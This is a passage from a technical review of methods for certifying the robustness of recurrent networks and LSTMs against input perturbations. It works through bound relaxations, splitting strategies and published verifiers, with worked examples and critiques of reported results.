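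Widening the interval affects the error differently for the two functions. For ReLU, stretching an interval around 0 by a factor of ten makes the gap between the lines exactly ten times as large. Tanh is nearly straight close to 0, so its lines are at most about 0.008 apart on $[-0.1, 0.3]$, but as much as 1.5 apart on $[-1, 3]$. The analysis of a tanh network therefore loses little precision until the intervals become wide, when it loses a great deal.

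### Backward substitution through time

To bound the margin, the verifier starts at the last step and works back to the frames. Write $z_t$ for the vector of pre-activations at step $t$ and $b_h$ for the bias vector of the cell. The margin between the original class $j$ and another class $i$ is a weighted sum of the last hidden state,

$$m = k_T h_T + d$$

where the row $k_T$ is row $j$ of $W_y$ minus row $i$, and $d$ is the difference between the two output biases.

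Each entry of $h_T$ is an activation function applied to a pre-activation. Where the weight in $k_T$ is positive or zero, the verifier puts the lower line in place of the activation function, and where the weight is negative, it puts the upper line. Both choices can only make the sum smaller. Let $g_T$ be the row $k_T$ with each entry multiplied by the slope of the chosen line, and let $e_T$ be the sum of the intercepts, each multiplied by its entry of $k_T$. Then

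$$m \geq g_T z_T + e_T + d$$

Now insert $z_T = W_h h_{T-1} + W_x x_T + b_h$. The part that contains the previous hidden state is $k_{T-1} h_{T-1}$ with $k_{T-1} = g_T W_h$, which has the same form as the starting expression. After $T$ repetitions only the starting state and the frames are left:

$$m \geq d + g_1 W_h h_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( g_t W_x x_t + g_t b_h + e_t \right)$$

This bound is linear in every frame, so its minimum over a ball has a formula. Let $w = g_t W_x$ be the row of weights on frame $t$. A change $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p \leq \varepsilon$ can lower $w\,\delta$ by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_q$, where the dual norm $q$ satisfies $1/p + 1/q = 1$. Under the $L_\infty$ norm, the worst change moves every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight, which gives the sum of the absolute weights, the $L_1$ norm. The $L_2$ norm is its own dual. The final bound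 is

$$m \geq d + g_1 W_h h_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( g_t W_x x_{0,t} - \varepsilon \|g_t W_x\|_q + g_t b_h + e_t \right)$$

and a positive result for every other class is a certificate.

In the worked example, the weights on $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1, 1 and −1. With parallel lines, $a \geq 0.75x_1$ and $b \geq -0.25x_1$, and $c$ is exact, so

$$m \geq 0.75x_1 - 0.25x_1 - (x_1 + 1) + 1.1 = -0.5x_1 + 0.1$$

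At the recorded value of 0.1, this is 0.05. Subtracting $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$ for the radius leaves −0.05, the same value the zonotope gives.

The formula also covers two of the smaller perturbation sets defined earlier. If all the frames share an $L_2$ budget, the verifier replaces the sum of the norms $\|g_t W_x\|_2$ with the square root of the sum of their squares. If only one frame may change, it uses the largest norm. The neuron intervals can stay the same, since they hold for the ball around each frame and therefore for these subsets.

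The verifier needs an interval for every pre-activation before it can draw the lines. It can also find these intervals by backward substitution, starting from each pre-activation instead of the margin. Step $t$ then takes $t$ single-step substitutions, each done for a whole layer of neurons at once, so the total grows with the square of the sequence length. A sequence of 32 frames takes $1 + 2 + \dots + 32 = 528$ substitutions.

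### Choosing the lower line

The slope of the lower line can decide whether a proof succeeds. With $a \geq x_1$ and $b \geq 0$, the example gives

$$m \geq x_1 + 0 - (x_1 + 1) + 1.1 = 0.1$$

which is exact. A common rule would select precisely these lines. The area between the line $\alpha z$ and the ReLU is

$$\frac{\alpha\, l^2 + (1 - \alpha)\, u^2}{2}$$

so the area is smallest for $\alpha = 1$ if $u$ is larger than $-l$, and for $\alpha = 0$ if it is smaller. For $a$, with the interval $[-0.1, 0.3]$, the rule chooses the slope 1. For $b$, with $[-0.3, 0.1]$, it chooses 0.

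However, the rule is applied to each neuron separately, without accounting for the margin. If the recorded value is −0.1 instead of 0.1, $x_1$ lies between −0.3 and 0.1, and the true minimum is still 0.1. Under the rule, the lower bounds are now $a \geq 0$ and $b \geq -x_1$, so $m \geq -2x_1 + 0.1$, which gives a bound of −0.1 on this interval, looser than even the bound from boxes.

| Enclosure | Bound for $x_1$ in [−0.1, 0.3] | Bound for $x_1$ in [−0.3, 0.1] |
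|---|---|---|
| Boxes | −0.2 | 0 |
| Zonotope, or two parallel lines | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Two lines, lower one with the smallest area | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Triangles and a linear program | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| True minimum | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Every bound in the table is valid, so a verifier may compute several and keep the largest. Every slope between 0 and 1 is also sound, so the verifier can adjust the slopes by gradient descent to raise the final margin. In the example, this would find $a \geq x_1$ and $b \geq 0$ for either interval. Ryou and colleagues report that, in earlier work on ReLU networks, minimizing the gap at each neuron did not reliably give the best final result. They also use gradient descent to adjust the bounds on the products inside an LSTM.

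### How errors grow over time

Boxes can widen at every step even when the network brings hidden states closer together. Suppose two neurons are always active and $W_h$ rotates the hidden state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 10%, so the distance between any two hidden states also shrinks by 10% per step. Each entry of $W_h$ is 0.64 or −0.64. The width of a box depends on the absolute values of the weights, so it grows by a factor of $0.64 + 0.64$, or about 1.27, per step. After ten steps without any new perturbation, two hidden states are about a third as far apart as at the start, but the box is 11 times as wide.

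Linear bounds represent a rotation exactly. Their error comes from the activation functions, and the recurrent weights determine how much of it reaches the margin. When the upper and lower bounds on an undecided ReLU are parallel lines, the gap between them is $-lu/(u-l)$. Backward substitution multiplies an error at neuron $r$ of step $t$ by entry $r$ of $k_t$. Since $k_t = g_{t+1}W_h$, that entry contains a factor of $W_h$ for every later step. An error in the first frames may therefore outweigh all the later ones if these repeated products grow, but it affects the margin less if they shrink.

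An early error can also cause new ones. Suppose the network passes $m$ through a ReLU before another step. The true values of $m$ run from 0.1 to 0.3, so this ReLU is always active and needs no relaxation. But the inexact lines at the first step put $m$ between −0.05 and 0.3, so the verifier has to treat the ReLU as undecided and relax it with two lines that are 0.043 apart.

Ko and colleagues tested their verifier POPQORN, which uses linear bounds, on plain recurrent networks that classify images of handwritten digits cut into frames. With 32 hidden neurons, the average certified $L_2$ radius was 0.203 for 4 frames, 0.105 for 7 and 0.049 for 14. An attack altered the predicted class with changes whose average size was 1.38, 1.03 and 0.76, respectively. The ratio of attack size to certified radius therefore rose from about 7 to 10 and then to 15. The smallest change that alters the class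 is somewhere between the two values, so part of this gap may be due to a weaker attack on longer sequences.

The error does not have to keep growing. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025) bound the Lipschitz constant of plain tanh networks. This constant is the largest factor by which a network can magnify the Euclidean size of a change in its input. They unroll the network and use the fact that the slope of tanh between any two points is between 0 and 1. This gives a quadratic inequality for each neuron that links the change in its pre-activation to the change in its output. They then use a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation over matrices, to find the smallest bound they can prove from these inequalities.

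Hamelbeck and Schiffer tested 100 networks that predict the water levels in three connected tanks, on sequences of 1 to 100 steps. They compared the proven Lipschitz constant with the largest value found by a gradient ascent search for the pair of inputs whose difference the network magnifies most. At one step, the proven constant was less than 1% above the search's value. The gap widened with sequence length and levelled off at about 30%, which they attribute to compounding over-approximation. They trained the networks so that $W_h$ shortens every nonzero vector, which makes differences between hidden states die out. In the worst pair of 100-step inputs that the search found, the two sequences differed only near the end. A network without this property may have no Lipschitz constant that holds at every length.

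Such a constant $L$ also gives robustness certificates for a classifier. The difference between two scores changes by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L$ times the size of the input change, so a margin of $M$ proves robustness for a shared $L_2$ budget of any radius below $M/(\sqrt{2}\,L)$. Because $L$ must cover even the most sensitive input, the certified radius may be much too small for an ordinary one. Hamelbeck and Schiffer limited the tank networks' inputs to their known range, −1 to 1, but this lowered the constants by only 1.1% on average.

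### Splitting a neuron

When the bounds are too loose for a proof, a verifier can split undecided neurons, as the exact methods do, but only a few times. In the example, splitting $a$ gives one branch with $x_1 \geq 0$ and one with $x_1 \leq 0$. For $x_1$ between 0 and 0.3, $a$ is $x_1$ and $b$ is 0, so the margin is 0.1. For $x_1$ between −0.1 and 0, $a$ is 0 and $b$ is $-x_1$, so the margin is $-2x_1 + 0.1$, which is at least 0.1. The proof succeeds in both branches, which together cover every allowed frame.

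This proof needs the sign of the pre-activation to limit $x_1$ as well. Suppose the verifier sets $a$ to 0 on the negative branch but still lets $x_1$ range from −0.1 to 0.3 and leaves the line for $b$ unchanged. Then

$$m \geq 0 - 0.25x_1 - (x_1 + 1) + 1.1 = -1.25x_1 + 0.1$$

and at $x_1 = 0.3$ the bound is −0.275. That is worse than the −0.05 from before the split, although the description of $a$ on this branch is now exact. The result is sound, because it covers more cases than it has to, but those extra cases contradict the branch. The positive branch gives 0.025 under the same treatment and still succeeds. Splitting $b$ too makes matters worse, because the branch with $a = 0$ and $b = -x_1$ then gives −0.5.

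A split can still help without this limit on $x_1$. Where the bound on the margin uses the upper line of the ReLU, both branches improve, because 0 and $z$ are both below that line over the whole interval. Where it uses the lower line, as it does for $a$ and $b$, the bound can get worse.

The verifier can use the sign condition directly in the backward substitution. On the negative branch $x_1$ is at most 0, so adding a positive multiple of $x_1$ to a lower bound never raises it, and the bound stays valid. Adding $1.25x_1$ to $-1.25x_1 + 0.1$ leaves 0.1 for every $x_1$, so the verifier proves this branch without solving a linear program. For a neuron at a later step, the verifier adds a multiple of its pre-activation when the substitution reaches that step, then carries it back to the frames with the rest of the bound. Beta-CROWN, a method for feed-forward networks that Lin and Hong cite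 among related work, uses multipliers of this kind.

### Splitting by attribution score

A network with 128 hidden neurons and 32 steps has 4,096 activation functions, so a verifier can split only a tiny fraction of them. Lin and Hong use SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each part of a network contributes to an output, to choose which ones. A bad choice can waste splits but cannot lead to a false proof. Their program first tries linear bounds based on those of POPQORN. If these give no proof, it estimates the contribution of every hidden neuron at every step from the gradient of the original class's score, averaged over randomly perturbed inputs. It then splits the five undecided neurons with the largest estimates, earliest first, because an early split can improve the bounds at every later step. It stops after at most 31 splits, the number in a full binary tree of depth five.

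A split at zero makes a ReLU exact but is not always the best choice for tanh or the sigmoid, where the program can instead choose the point that leaves the smallest total area between the new lines. Lin and Hong state that this never loosens the abstraction, since leaving the interval whole is one of the options. This is true of the area at the neuron, but the resulting bound can still loosen. In the worked example, the split reduced the area at $a$ to zero, yet the bound on the negative branch fell from −0.05 to −0.275.

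Lin and Hong's published algorithm does not carry the sign condition back to earlier steps. After a split at step $t$, it recomputes the intervals only for the steps after $t$, and the formula for the final bound lets every frame range over its whole ball. Some of the proofs it misses may therefore be possible without more splits if it makes better use of the existing ones. The paper's numerical example does not test this, because it assumes the bounds on the two branches instead of computing them from a network.

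The experiments used an $L_2$ ball around each frame. For each of the 50 inputs per dataset, the program raised the radius from 0.005 in steps of 0.001, up to a maximum of 0.1, until the unsplit bounds failed to prove robustness. It then tried splitting at that radius. Lin and Hong call an input recovered if splitting gave a proof. The table shows how many of the failed inputs they recovered on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs that they cut into frames.

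| Network | 8 steps | 12 steps | 24 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, width 16 | 24 of 43 | 16 of 47 | 16 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| ReLU, width 32 | 33 of 47 | 20 of 50 | 19 of 50 | 17 of 50 |
| ReLU, width 64 | 32 of 50 | 26 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Tanh, width 16 | 35 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 16 of 50 |
| Tanh, width 32 | 28 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 13 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Tanh, width 64 | 30 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 11 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

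At width 128 and 32 steps, the ReLU network recovered 4 of 50. On pen strokes of handwritten digits, with 30 to 45 steps, the counts ranged from 30 of 50 for a tanh network of width 16 to none for one of width 128. Lin and Hong attribute the decline with length to the fixed number of splits, which removes a smaller share of the accumulated error on a longer sequence. The photograph results don't isolate the effect of length, because cutting the same picture into more frames also makes each frame smaller and, since every frame may change by the full radius, allows a larger total change to the picture.

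Each input failed at its own radius, so the 33 of 47 is not a certified share at any one radius. The gain in radius may also be very small. Unless the unsplit bounds failed at the first radius tested, they had already succeeded at a radius 0.001 lower, and the count does not measure how much further splitting could raise the certified radius. An input whose certified radius rises from 0.030 to 0.031 counts as recovered, and so does one that splitting could have taken to 0.05.

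Splitting always took longer than using the unsplit bounds, and it took longer for tanh than for ReLU because the program has to draw new lines for tanh on each branch. Lin and Hong acknowledge that other random perturbations could change the ranking of neurons and that retraining the networks could change the results.

They also tried small LSTMs on handwritten digits, with 1 to 7 steps, splitting at the sigmoid and tanh gates. With 32 hidden units, they recovered 14 of 16 failed inputs at one step, 23 of 34 at two, 18 of 50 at four and 8 of 50 at seven. The number recovered peaked at two steps, as they note, but the share of failures recovered at this width fell each time the sequence got longer, from 88% to 16%. They attribute the drop on longer sequences to the gates, because each added step brings four more gate relaxations and one split can tighten only one of them.

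## Bounds for LSTM networks

Two lines are enough to enclose an activation function in a plain cell, because its output depends on a single number. An LSTM also multiplies numbers that both depend on the frames. For each coordinate, every step computes three products: the forget gate times the old cell state, the input gate times the candidate, and the output gate times the tanh of the new cell state. They take two forms,

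$$\mathrm{sig}(x)\,y \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{sig}(x)\tanh(y)$$

Here $x$ is the pre-activation of a gate. In the first form, $y$ is the old cell state. In the second, $y$ is the candidate's pre-activation or the new cell state. Over a rectangle of values for $x$ and $y$, each product is a curved surface, so a verifier needs one plane below it and one above it. A network with 32 hidden units and four frames has up to 384 products, so the verifier needs up to 768 planes.

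### A surface between two planes

Let $x$ and $y$ both lie between −1 and 1. The sigmoid is always positive, so $\mathrm{sig}(x)\tanh(y)$ is smallest when $x = 1$ and $y = -1$, which gives $0.731 \times (-0.762) = -0.557$. By symmetry, the largest value is 0.557. A box therefore gives the product the same bounds, $[-0.557, 0.557]$, for every $x$ and $y$ in this range.

A valid pair of planes for the same square is

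$$-0.1x + 0.28y - 0.177 \;\leq\; \mathrm{sig}(x)\tanh(y) \;\leq\; 0.1x + 0.28y + 0.177$$

The average gap between two planes over a rectangle is their gap at its centre, which is 0.354 here. The box leaves a gap of 1.114 everywhere. The planes' average gap is close to the minimum, since no pair of bounding planes can have one below 0.352. The product is −0.557 at the corner $(1, -1)$ and 0.205 at $(-1, 1)$, so a plane below both values can be no higher than their average, −0.176, at the centre. By symmetry, the upper plane can be no lower than 0.176 there.

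The planes allow the same overall range as the box, but they also preserve the link between the product and $y$. This matters when $y$ reaches the output by another route as well. Suppose the margin is

$$m = \mathrm{sig}(x)\tanh(y) - 0.3y + 0.35$$

The box gives $m \geq -0.557 - 0.3 + 0.35 = -0.507$. The lower plane gives $m \geq -0.1x - 0.02y + 0.173$, which is at least 0.053, so the proof succeeds. The true minimum is 0.093.

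Backward substitution works as it does for a plain cell, except that planes replace lines. At each product, the bound continues along two paths, one through the gate and one through the cell state or candidate.

### Planes found by gradient descent

No simple formula gives the best plane, so POPQORN, the 2019 verifier of Ko and colleagues, finds each plane by solving a constrained optimisation problem with gradient descent. Even on a server with 16 GPUs, certifying 1,000 images took about four hours for LSTMs with 4 frames and a day for LSTMs with 14.

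The table gives average $L_\infty$ radii for networks with 32 hidden units that classify handwritten digits, when every frame may change.

| Frames | Plain network, certified | LSTM, certified | LSTM, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0190 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 |
| 7 | 0.0131 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 |
| 14 | 0.0083 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 |

The certified radii are slightly larger for the LSTMs than for the plain networks, although the LSTMs need more relaxations. The certified radii for the LSTMs are still much smaller than the successful attacks, which were about 13 times as large for 4 frames and 32 times as large for 14.

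Ko and colleagues also certified one frame at a time, to find which parts of an input the network is most sensitive to. For pen strokes, later points tended to have larger certified radii than earlier ones. They attributed this to later points having less influence on the overall shape, since a point affects only the points after it. Ryou and colleagues saw the same pattern on images but attributed it to the verifier, because an approximation error at the first frame passes through every later step, while an error at the last frame affects only the output. A small certified radius may therefore indicate loose bounds rather than a sensitive frame. The same doubt applies to the words that Ko and colleagues identified as sensitive in questions, such as "name" and "mountain". Attacking each frame separately would help distinguish the two explanations.

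### Parallel planes

Cert-RNN, which Du and colleagues published in 2021, uses zonotopes. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the method encloses tanh between two parallel lines and each product between two planes. The planes must be parallel because a zonotope uses a single new variable to represent the position between them.

In the example, $0.384y - 0.18$ and $0.384y + 0.18$ are valid parallel planes. Their gap is 0.36, slightly more than the average gap of the tilted pair, and they ignore $x$ altogether. Yet they give a better bound on the margin:

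$$m \geq 0.084y + 0.17 \geq 0.086$$

The tilted pair gave 0.053. A smaller volume between the planes thus does not guarantee a better final bound.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) say in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* that Cert-RNN gets better results than POPQORN because it uses tighter lines for the activation functions and treats the products case by case. Cert-RNN may need more computation, though. When Zhang and colleagues used each method to train a 32-unit LSTM, one pass over a set of film reviews took 14,393 seconds with Cert-RNN and 461 with POPQORN. With 64 units, Cert-RNN ran out of time or GPU memory.

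### Planes from sampled points

Prover, the verifier by Ryou and colleagues, looks for the plane below the surface that leaves the smallest volume between the two. The exact problem has infinitely many constraints, one for each point of the rectangle, so Prover samples 100 random points and requires the plane to lie below the surface only at those. The result is a linear program with three unknowns, $A$, $B$ and $C$, which a solver solves quickly.

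The plane may still cut through the surface between the sampled points, in which case it is not a valid bound. The program therefore computes the largest violation and moves the plane by that amount. For example, the plane $-0.1x + 0.28y - 0.15$ exceeds the surface most at the corner $(1, -1)$, where it is 0.027 too high. Lowering it by 0.027 gives the valid plane used above.

Finding the largest violation doesn't require a search. The difference between the surface and the plane is smallest at a corner, at a point on an edge where the derivative along the edge is zero, or at an interior point where both partial derivatives are zero. Write $s$ for $\mathrm{sig}(x)$. For the product $\mathrm{sig}(x)\tanh(y)$, the interior points satisfy

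$$s^4 - (2 + B)s^3 + (1 + 2B)s^2 - Bs - A^2 = 0$$

and the edges lead to quadratic equations. The program evaluates the difference at all the solutions and at the four corners. For $\mathrm{sig}(x)\,y$, the edges and corners are enough, because every interior point with zero derivatives is a saddle point.

The published worked example contains an error. It gives $0.04o + 0.46c + 0.01$ as a lower plane for $\mathrm{sig}(o)\tanh(c)$, with $o$ between 0.4 and 1.6. At $c = 0$ the product is 0, but the plane is positive. The offset step is meant to prevent this, so the example's numbers must be wrong, though this doesn't show that the program is wrong.

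Ryou and colleagues compared Prover with POPQORN on ten images, using a 32-unit LSTM with seven frames and changing one frame at a time. Prover certified a larger radius at every frame. For the first frame, the hardest, the single-plane version of Prover took an average of 65 seconds per image, while POPQORN took 2,160.

### Averaging several planes

The best plane for each product separately may not be the best for the margin, as with the parallel planes. A second version of Prover therefore computes several planes and takes a weighted average. If every plane lies below the surface, so does their average, as long as the weights are positive and add up to 1. The program can adjust the weights within these limits without invalidating the proof.

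In the example, giving the tilted lower plane a weight of 0.8 and the parallel one a weight of 0.2 produces

$$m \geq -0.08x + 0.0008y + 0.1724 \geq 0.0916$$

This is better than either plane alone and close to the true minimum of 0.093. If the constant in the margin were 0.26 instead of 0.35, the average would still give a proof, but neither plane alone would.

Prover computes five planes for each side of each surface. It fits one to points from the whole rectangle and one to points from each of the four triangles formed by cutting the rectangle along either diagonal. Every plane, even one fitted to a triangle, must be valid on the whole rectangle. Gradient descent then adjusts all the weights together to raise the lower bound on the margin, for up to 100 rounds per rival class. POPQORN also uses gradient descent, but it fits the planes for each product without considering the margin.

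The table shows the certified share on handwritten digits when every frame may change by up to 0.01 in each coordinate.

| Frames | Hidden units | Layers | One plane | Five planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 89% | 91% |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 73% | 92% |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 65% | 95% |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 56% | 63% |

Adding layers reduced the share of inputs certified with one plane but not with five. Ryou and colleagues suggest that a deeper network has more weights to adjust, which lets the program compensate for the extra approximations. Adding frames reduced the share in both cases. On the largest network they tested, a movement classifier for smartphone sensor data with four layers of 256 units, using five planes also certified more inputs than using one at every radius.

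For speech, the program also has to bound the squares and logarithms in the feature computation. The chord is an upper bound for a square, and any tangent is a lower bound. But the logarithm that follows needs a positive input, and the tangent at the midpoint can fall below zero. For a number between 1 and 4, it gives the square a lower bound of −1.25 at the left end, so the program chooses a different tangent that stays just above zero. When Ryou and colleagues replaced these linear bounds with plain intervals, the single-plane version certified 61% of spoken digits instead of 86% at −90 dB, and 20% instead of 70% at −80 dB.

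### Adding a box

For tanh, as for ReLU, a zonotope can be looser than a box. On $[-3, 3]$, the parallel lines have a slope of 0.332, and the upper one reaches 1.43 at the right end, although tanh is always below 1. The box for the same interval is $[-0.995, 0.995]$.

RNN-Guard, a 2023 verifier by Zhang and colleagues, uses both a zonotope and a box. It intersects them after every nonlinear operation, so the next operation starts from narrower intervals. It computes the box for $\mathrm{sig}(x)\tanh(y)$ from the product's values at the corners of the input box, as in the calculation that gave ±0.557. The zonotope still tracks the relations between variables.

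On film reviews, the intersection raised the certified share from 6.80% to 14.81% for a 32-unit LSTM and from 5.79% to 10.58% for a 64-unit LSTM, in about the same running time. On a larger set of reviews from Yelp, the share for the 32-unit LSTM rose from 15.67% to 27.37%, and the running time increased by about a fifth. For GRUs the gain was about one percentage point or less. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger number of nonlinear operations in an LSTM, since the box can help at each one.

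Ko and colleagues and Ryou and colleagues had both certified image classifiers against changes to every frame before RNN-Guard, so RNN-Guard's claim to be the first certification method for changes to many frames at once isn't quite right.

### Flatter planes

DeepPrism, the verifier of Lin and colleagues, works with the solid enclosed by the two planes and the sides of the rectangle. Its volume is the rectangle's area times the gap between the planes at the rectangle's centre, so the program can minimise the volume directly instead of estimating it from sampled points.

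Minimising the volume between the two planes gives the same result whether they are chosen together or separately, because the gap is the height of the upper plane minus the height of the lower one, and no constraint involves both planes. The formula therefore does not support Lin and colleagues' argument that earlier methods lose precision by choosing the planes independently, and that minimising the volume creates a useful relationship between them. Prover's objective is the same volume, estimated from samples, and Lin and colleagues note that the two measures converge as the number of samples grows.

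The real difference is a second term in the objective, which penalises steep planes. Lin and colleagues introduce it to reduce the surface area of the solid. For each plane, the program adds up how far the heights at the four corners differ from the height at the centre. If the rectangle has half-widths $a$ and $b$, this sum is

$$4\max(|A|\,a,\; |B|\,b)$$

The program minimises $\alpha$ times the gap plus $(1 - \alpha)$ times the two sums. Lin and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001 and found that 0.674 worked best.

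This value gives the penalty great weight. Let $t$ be the larger of $|A|a$ and $|B|b$. Tilting a flat lower plane can raise its centre by at most $2t$. This improves the objective by at most $2\alpha t$, but adds a penalty of $4(1 - \alpha)t$. For any $\alpha$ up to 2/3, the penalty is at least as large as the improvement, so a flat plane is always optimal and the method reduces to boxes. A value of 0.674 allows only a little tilting. In the example, the optimal planes have slopes of about 0.15 and a gap of 0.50 at the centre, so they enclose a larger volume than the planes above.

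If the program follows the published formula, its advantage over a single Prover plane must come from flatter planes, not a smaller volume. Flat planes probably help because, like the box in RNN-Guard, they do not extend far beyond the range of the surface, which keeps the intervals at later steps narrower.

### The verifiers compared

The table compares RNN-Guard with the single-plane versions of Prover and DeepPrism. Lin and colleagues ran all three programs themselves, on 100 correctly classified inputs per test. The radius is the largest change to any coordinate, except for speech, where it is the level of the change to the waveform.

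| Data | Frames, units, layers | Radius | RNN-Guard | Prover | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4, 32, 1 | 0.012 | 40% | 45% | 83% |
| Handwritten digits | 4, 32, 2 | 0.012 | 25% | 49% | 68% |
| Handwritten digits | 4, 32, 3 | 0.012 | 20% | 25% | 59% |
| Handwritten digits | 4, 128, 1 | 0.012 | 62% | 86% | 93% |
| Handwritten digits | 7, 32, 1 | 0.012 | 7% | 14% | 53% |
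| Google Speech Commands | – | −100 dB | 20% | 44% | 46% |
| Google Speech Commands | – | −80 dB | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Spoken digits | – | −80 dB | 0% | 70% | 72% |
| Film reviews | – | 0.05 | 51% | 77% | 84% |
| Film reviews | – | 0.11 | 11% | 11% | 16% |

DeepPrism's advantage over Prover is large on images, moderate on film reviews and nearly absent on speech, where a difference of two percentage points is two recordings out of 100. On Google Speech Commands, a dataset of single spoken words in 35 classes, all three programs certify almost no recordings at −80 dB, even though a change at that level is at most 1/10,000 of the loudest sample.

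Lin and colleagues report the same figures for Prover on spoken digits as Ryou and colleagues (86% at −90 dB and 70% at −80 dB), which suggests that Lin and colleagues tested the same network and ran the program correctly. The figures for RNN-Guard are less reliable. Its shares on spoken digits and film reviews are identical at five successive radii (51%, 39%, 27%, 11% and 0%), although the data and the kinds of perturbation are different. At least one of these columns probably contains a copying error.

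The table also leaves out the stronger version of Prover. In a test on a network with 4 frames, 32 units and two layers, Ryou and colleagues certified 39% of the digits with one plane and 89% with five, at a radius of 0.013. The networks in the two papers were trained separately, so the 89% is not directly comparable with DeepPrism's 68%. The gain from 39% to 89% still shows that adding planes can improve the result more than changing how a single plane is chosen.

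DeepPrism also has a version with several planes, and Lin and colleagues found that it differs little from Prover's. They conclude that the choice of planes matters less when there are several, because gradient descent makes up for much of the difference. DeepPrism was slightly more precise but took longer.

How the program divides the rectangle mattered more on deeper networks. The table shows the shares that DeepPrism certified at a radius of 0.014 with 4 frames and 32 units.

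| Layers | Four triangles | Four rectangles | Sixteen rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 72% |
| 2 | 72% | 93% | 96% |
| 3 | 49% | 71% | 83% |

Finer divisions take much longer. On the three-layer network, sixteen rectangles took about 14 times as long as a single plane. The exact times are uncertain because some columns of running times are identical for different networks. On Google Speech Commands at −80 dB, sixteen rectangles raised the certified share only from 3% to 6%.

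On the network with seven frames, dividing the rectangle into two triangles certified 37% of the digits at a radius of 0.011, but a single plane certified 53% at the larger radius of 0.012. This is hard to reconcile with the method, because the plane for the whole rectangle is always among those that the program averages. With the right weights, the average could never do worse than that plane alone. Either gradient descent failed to find good weights, or the two tests used different inputs or networks.

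For averaging to be sound, every plane must also be valid on the whole rectangle. Ryou and colleagues state this condition, while Lin and colleagues describe each plane only as the bound for its own part.

### Splitting the range of a gate

Branch-and-bound divides the verification problem into parts, so the verifier can prove each part separately and use tighter planes in each. In the example, splitting the range of $x$ at 0 allows planes with a gap of less than 0.2 at the centre of each half, compared with at least 0.352 for the whole square. Dividing the rectangle only to find more planes does not divide the verification problem, because the final average still has to hold over the whole rectangle.

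*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GenBaB, which extends branch-and-bound from ReLU to other functions, including products. GenBaB splits the range of a number that enters a nonlinear operation. In an LSTM, the same number often enters two such operations, so a single split can tighten both relaxations. For example, the new cell state enters a tanh at the current step and the product with the forget gate at the next. A gate's pre-activation enters only one product, so splitting it tightens only one relaxation.

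GenBaB must decide which number to split and where to split it. Before any verification, it goes through a grid of possible intervals and finds, for each one, the split point that leaves the smallest total gap between the upper and lower bounds on the two sides. For a product, it measures this gap over both inputs, and for a number that enters several operations, it adds up the gaps. It stores the results in a table and later looks up the closest interval, so it does this work only once per network.

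Shi and colleagues choose which number to split by estimating how much each possible split would improve the final bound. Recomputing the bound for every candidate would take too long, so they reuse linear bounds that the program has already computed. After a split, GenBaB uses multipliers to include the new condition in the bound, as Beta-CROWN does.

Shi and colleagues report that GenBaB is effective on LSTMs and the gains are greatest for strongly nonlinear functions. Their main example is a feed-forward network with sine activations, for which the share of verified cases rose from 4% to 60%. GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN, the program that won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition in 2023 and 2024, though these overall wins don't show how well the program handles LSTMs.

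DiffRNN, which Mohammadinejad and colleagues published in 2021, bounds how far the outputs of two recurrent networks, such as an original and a compressed copy, can differ on the same input. A small difference does not make either network robust, but if it is smaller than a margin already proved for one network, the robustness proof can extend to the other.

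## Proofs against word and character edits

The verifiers in the last two sections cover continuous regions of frames. Word edits produce a finite list of sentences, but the list can be extremely long. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) lets every word of a film review change to a similar word. The median review in the IMDB dataset then has $10^{31}$ variants, and the maximum is $10^{271}$. A verifier can still cover them all by enclosing the permitted words in a simple shape and passing that shape through the network.

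### One box for all substitutes

Jia and colleagues enclose the embeddings of a word and all its substitutes in a box that runs, in each coordinate, from the smallest value among these words to the largest. The verifier then runs the LSTM once on these boxes, one per word, to cover every combination of substitutes. It bounds each gate's product by its values at the corners, as RNN-Guard later did.

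Like the ball around an embedding, the box contains vectors that match no word. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates $(u, v)$, "movie" is at $(0, 0)$, and its only substitute, "film", is at $(1, 1)$. The smallest box containing both is the unit square. If the margin is $u - v + 0.5$, it equals 0.5 for both words, so the network is robust to the substitution. But the margin is −0.5 at the corner $(0, 1)$, which matches no word, so the proof fails.

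To reduce this problem, Jia and colleagues pass each embedding through a trainable layer before drawing the box. In the example, a layer that computes $u - v$ sends both words to 0, so the box shrinks to a point. Drawing the box before applying the layer would give $[-1, 1]$. The order also mattered in practice. For a convolutional network, which reads short windows of words, they could certify at most 52.2% of the development reviews without the layer or with the box drawn before it.

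Giving all similar words the same embedding would automatically make a network robust to swapping one for another, but chains of similar words link words with opposite meanings. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 would share one embedding, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### Grouping hidden states by edits

*Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) presents ARC, a verifier that handles both length-changing edits and limits on the number of substitutions. One box per word can express neither. The user describes the edits as rewrite rules. Each rule specifies which words or phrases it applies to, what may replace them, and how many times it may be applied to a sentence. A deletion rule replaces a word with nothing. The rules apply to separate parts of the original sentence, so no edit can alter the result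 of another.

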